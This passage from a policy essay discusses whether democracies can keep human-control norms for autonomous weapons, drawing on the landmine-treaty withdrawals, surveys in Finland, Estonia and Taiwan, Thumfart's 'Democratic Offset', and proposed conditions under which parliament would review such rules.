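| Lithuania | 107 to 0, May | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81 to 1, June | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157 to 18, June | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 413 to 15, June (lower house) | 20 February 2026 |

Poland has since announced plans to make antipersonnel mines again. Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty delays any withdrawal by a country at war until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, a step the text doesn't provide for and other members disputed.

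These votes don't measure public opinion, and nobody seems to have polled all five countries with the same question. In Finland, at least, some of the pressure to withdraw came from citizens. Before the government decided, a citizens' initiative had collected the 50,000 signatures it needed to reach parliament.

The withdrawals support only part of the objection. Finland joined the landmine treaty in 2012, knowing that Russia was outside it and had millions of mines, and then destroyed about a million of its own. A rival's refusal to join was not enough to break the norm. Finland left 13 years later because it had come to fear an invasion. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision and warned that weakening the ban would make it easier for others to use mines again. Still, the treaty has a poor record for a norm meant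 to apply in war, since five of the six NATO members with a land border with Russia have left.

The treaty's exit rules did some good. A government that wanted to leave had to give six months' notice and explain its reasons, and each of the five also won a vote in parliament. A Pentagon official can replace the American directive on autonomous weapons much more easily. But a durable norm also has to hold when it puts an army at a disadvantage, and these five countries gave theirs up before it did. They had little room for compromise, since a country under a total ban can only comply or leave.

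### What people in threatened countries think

Living near a dangerous neighbour does not necessarily make people accept autonomous weapons. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, Finns rated a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention at 4.22 out of 7. This was the third-lowest rating of the nine countries, above only Germany and the UK and well below Spain's 4.87. Finns are not unusually reluctant to fight, and they agreed more strongly than Germans (5.55 to 4.60) that their country should do everything in its power, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states.

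Taiwan fits the objection better, since its rating of 5.06 was higher than that of the United States or any of the six European countries. But Taiwanese respondents also agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, rating the statement 5.71 out of 7, compared with 6.12 in Finland.

Taiwan's greater support for military AI may come more from optimism about the technology than from fear of China. Taiwanese respondents saw much more benefit in AI generally, scoring 5.00 on that scale to Finland's 4.11. Given how closely perceived benefit and support for military AI were related in the survey, a rough estimate is that this difference would correspond to about 0.4 points of support. The actual gap in support, averaged over all six military uses, was 0.51.

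In Finland, each point less trust in Russia was associated with about 0.05 points more support for military AI, which amounts to a difference of only 0.3 points between complete trust and none. The association was the same size in Spain and Italy, which are much further from Russia.

In *Lay representations of artificial intelligence and autonomous military machines* (2023), Wagner, Viidalepp and colleagues, including Eleri Lillemäe, studied how people reason about such machines. The Estonian team held six focus groups with 53 people, four in Estonian and two in Russian. Participants watched a one-minute film of a small armed vehicle in a forest and discussed what it would be like to face one in battle. Several worried that a machine would not understand a soldier who raised his hands to surrender. They argued that only a fully trustworthy machine should act alone, and that no machine could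 be fully trusted because programmers make mistakes and hackers break in. The groups also agreed that a commander who orders such a weapon into action should answer for any unlawful killings.

The film may have encouraged this preference, because it showed a human operator's hands firing the weapon. The timing of the Estonian research matters more, because most of the work must have finished before Russia's full-scale invasion or within weeks of it. Wagner was already summarising the research in April 2022, when he said in Research in Estonia's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots, study shows* (2022) that most civilians would accept such vehicles only under constant human control.

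Lillemäe, Talves and Wagner also analysed a 2021 survey of Estonians. Jungherr and colleagues cite this work among studies suggesting that general views of AI carry over to national security. If so, Estonians' pride in their digital government could increase support for military AI whatever Russia does. The government is already pursuing it. In March 2025 Estonia's defence ministry published an ambitious military AI strategy, days after announcing that defence spending would rise from 3.3% to 5% of GDP, according to Breaking Defense's *Estonia pledges major investments in military AI* (2025).

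Officers in a threatened country seem to want a person involved too. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The students strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stayed "on the loop", which usually means supervising the machine rather than approving every attack.

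Some evidence suggests that public support for such norms could weaken. Biały and colleagues describe an American experiment in which support for autonomous weapons rose when respondents read that other countries or violent groups were developing them. A government that wanted to drop a norm would tell its citizens about such developments. The Finnish and Estonian survey answers also come from countries at peace, and Finland's politicians supported the landmine ban for years before they voted to leave it. Still, the surveys rule out the crude version of the objection, that a frightened public stops caring who makes the decision.

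### Is public argument a military advantage?

The political theorist Johannes Thumfart rejects the assumption that open debate is a handicap. In 2023 he proposed a "Democratic Offset", in which democracies would build disagreement into the way they develop and use AI weapons. The name comes from a Pentagon strategy of 2014–18 that sought a technological lead over Russia and China. Thumfart accepts that authoritarian states may get ahead in some kinds of AI because they collect data freely and have fewer scruples, but he thinks democracies can make up the difference through this built-in disagreement.

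Thumfart's argument starts from the duty to disobey illegal orders. Under customary law, a soldier who obeys an unlawful order is still responsible if he knew it was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly so. Human control therefore protects civilians only if the human can refuse. Refusing is far more dangerous in a dictatorship, where people also get no practice in contradicting authority in peacetime. He concludes that "meaningful human control" means little unless one considers what kind of society the operator lives in. He suggests software that warns an operator when an order looks illegal, or even blocks the order, with people able to challenge the software's decisions.

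Thumfart adds that debate improves decisions because people with different outlooks notice different problems, and nobody can tell beforehand whose idea will prove right. He therefore argues that developers of military AI should consult the people it affects and offer at least one alternative way of representing the same data. He concedes that security would keep some of this out of public view. He does not support a general ban, which he thinks is unlikely and might help the states that ignored it.

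Very little of this is evidence about weapons. The research Thumfart cites on diverse teams comes largely from management studies, and he calls his own conclusions philosophical speculation that others should test. In one of his best examples, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a computer warning of an American missile attack in 1983 and may have prevented a nuclear war. The example shows the value of a person questioning a machine, but it counts against Thumfart because Petrov did so in a dictatorship. Thumfart also repeats Eric Schmidt's claim that Chinese censorship would prevent a success like ChatGPT, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have since released very capable chatbots.

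His evidence from Ukraine is stronger. Ukrainian volunteers have gathered intelligence, raised money and flown drones on their own initiative, which shows that free citizens can organise quickly in a war, but not that they wrote better rules by debating them. Nor has anyone tested whether soldiers from countries that hold citizens' assemblies are more likely to refuse illegal orders.

The link to disobedience still helps with the case of the drone that loses contact. While the operator can see the target, she can call off the attack if children appear beside the truck. If the drone goes looking for another truck after losing contact, nobody can refuse at that moment. The commander could have refused to launch it, but he knew less at launch than the operator would have seen later. This is a reason to keep human approval even if machines make no more mistakes than people.

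### Rules that cost little, and rules that cost more

How much a rival gains by ignoring a rule depends on what the rule requires. Suppose Britain recorded every strike by an autonomous weapon and investigated the errors, while Russia did neither. Britain would have to pay for storage and investigators, and the findings would sometimes be embarrassing, but Russia's failure to keep records would not make British drones less effective. Engineers might even improve the drones by using the records to learn why the software misclassified a tractor as a truck. A government under threat has little reason to abandon such a rule, though it may want to keep the records secret.

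Jamming complicates even this, because an attack drone that has lost its link cannot send its last images, and the explosion usually destroys its memory. The duty would have to cover the records that can survive: the approval, the software version, the footage sent before contact was lost, and any images from a second drone.

Requiring approval under jamming can be a much greater disadvantage. CSIS estimates that a unit without autonomous navigation needs about five times as many drones for each hit. An army that gave up autonomous navigation while its enemy kept it would run short of drones, and its crews would spend longer within range of enemy fire.

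But the software behind those estimates mostly steers a drone to a target that a person has already chosen. An army would keep most of the benefit under a rule that let the drone finish an approved attack, but would lose most of it if approval ended when the drone lost its link to the operator. Forbidding the drone to search for a second truck would instead give up the chance to hit vehicles that no operator has seen, and there seems to be no good public estimate of what that is worth. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but where it works, an army gives up much less by keeping a person in control.

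A citizens' panel should therefore hear how much each version of a rule would disadvantage their own side if the enemy ignored it. Members might accept a greater disadvantage for one rule than for another, and a ministry could not later claim that the members hadn't known about it.

### Setting conditions for review

A panel doesn't have to choose between an absolute rule and none. It could recommend that approval lapse with the link and also say when parliament should think again. For example:

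- **What starts a review.** An inspector with security clearance reports either that jamming has stopped more than half of approved attacks for three months, even with cable-guided drones in use, or that a new model hits the wrong vehicle in fewer than one in 100 realistic tests.
- **Who decides.** Parliament votes within 30 days. The rule stays in force until it does.
- **How long a change lasts.** Any suspension ends after six months unless parliament renews it, and members of the original panel give their opinion before it votes on renewal.

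The numbers are only illustrations, and citizens might choose stricter ones. A government under pressure would still have a legal way to loosen the rule temporarily, instead of abandoning it as the five countries did with the landmine ban.

Conditional norms have survived a major war before. When states banned the use of poison gas in 1925, Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right to use it against an enemy that broke the ban. The main armies in Europe then fought the Second World War without using gas against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably explains most of this, along with the difficulty of using gas well. It is less clear that the same fear would deter anyone from using autonomous drones, because a drone that chose its own target looks much like one that a pilot was flying, while a gas attack is hard to mistake for anything else.

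A rival's conduct makes a poor trigger because it is hard to verify. Specialists already disagree about whether Russia has fielded fully autonomous weapons. A minister who wanted to escape the rule could cite an ambiguous video and claim that the enemy had broken it first. Test results and losses to jamming are easier for an inspector to check, though the inspector would still rely on the armed forces for much of the data.

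Even good conditions for suspending the norm would weaken it. Companies would develop the forbidden software in advance to have it ready for a suspension, and an army with a weapon ready will press to use it. Other countries would feel less pressure to follow the norm, since much of the landmine treaty's effect on outsiders probably came from treating the weapon as unacceptable in any circumstances. Some citizens would also object to the conditions because they believe that no machine should decide to kill a human being, even if jamming becomes more effective.

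A panel could meet part of that objection by making only some of its rules conditional. The duty to maintain human approval could be open to review for attacks on vehicles and equipment, while the ban on machines choosing people as targets would have no exceptions. The law of war already works in a similar way, since an army may not attack civilians even if its enemy has done so. The two rules would overlap because most trucks have a driver. The panel would have to decide whether attacking an occupied truck counts as attacking a vehicle or a person.
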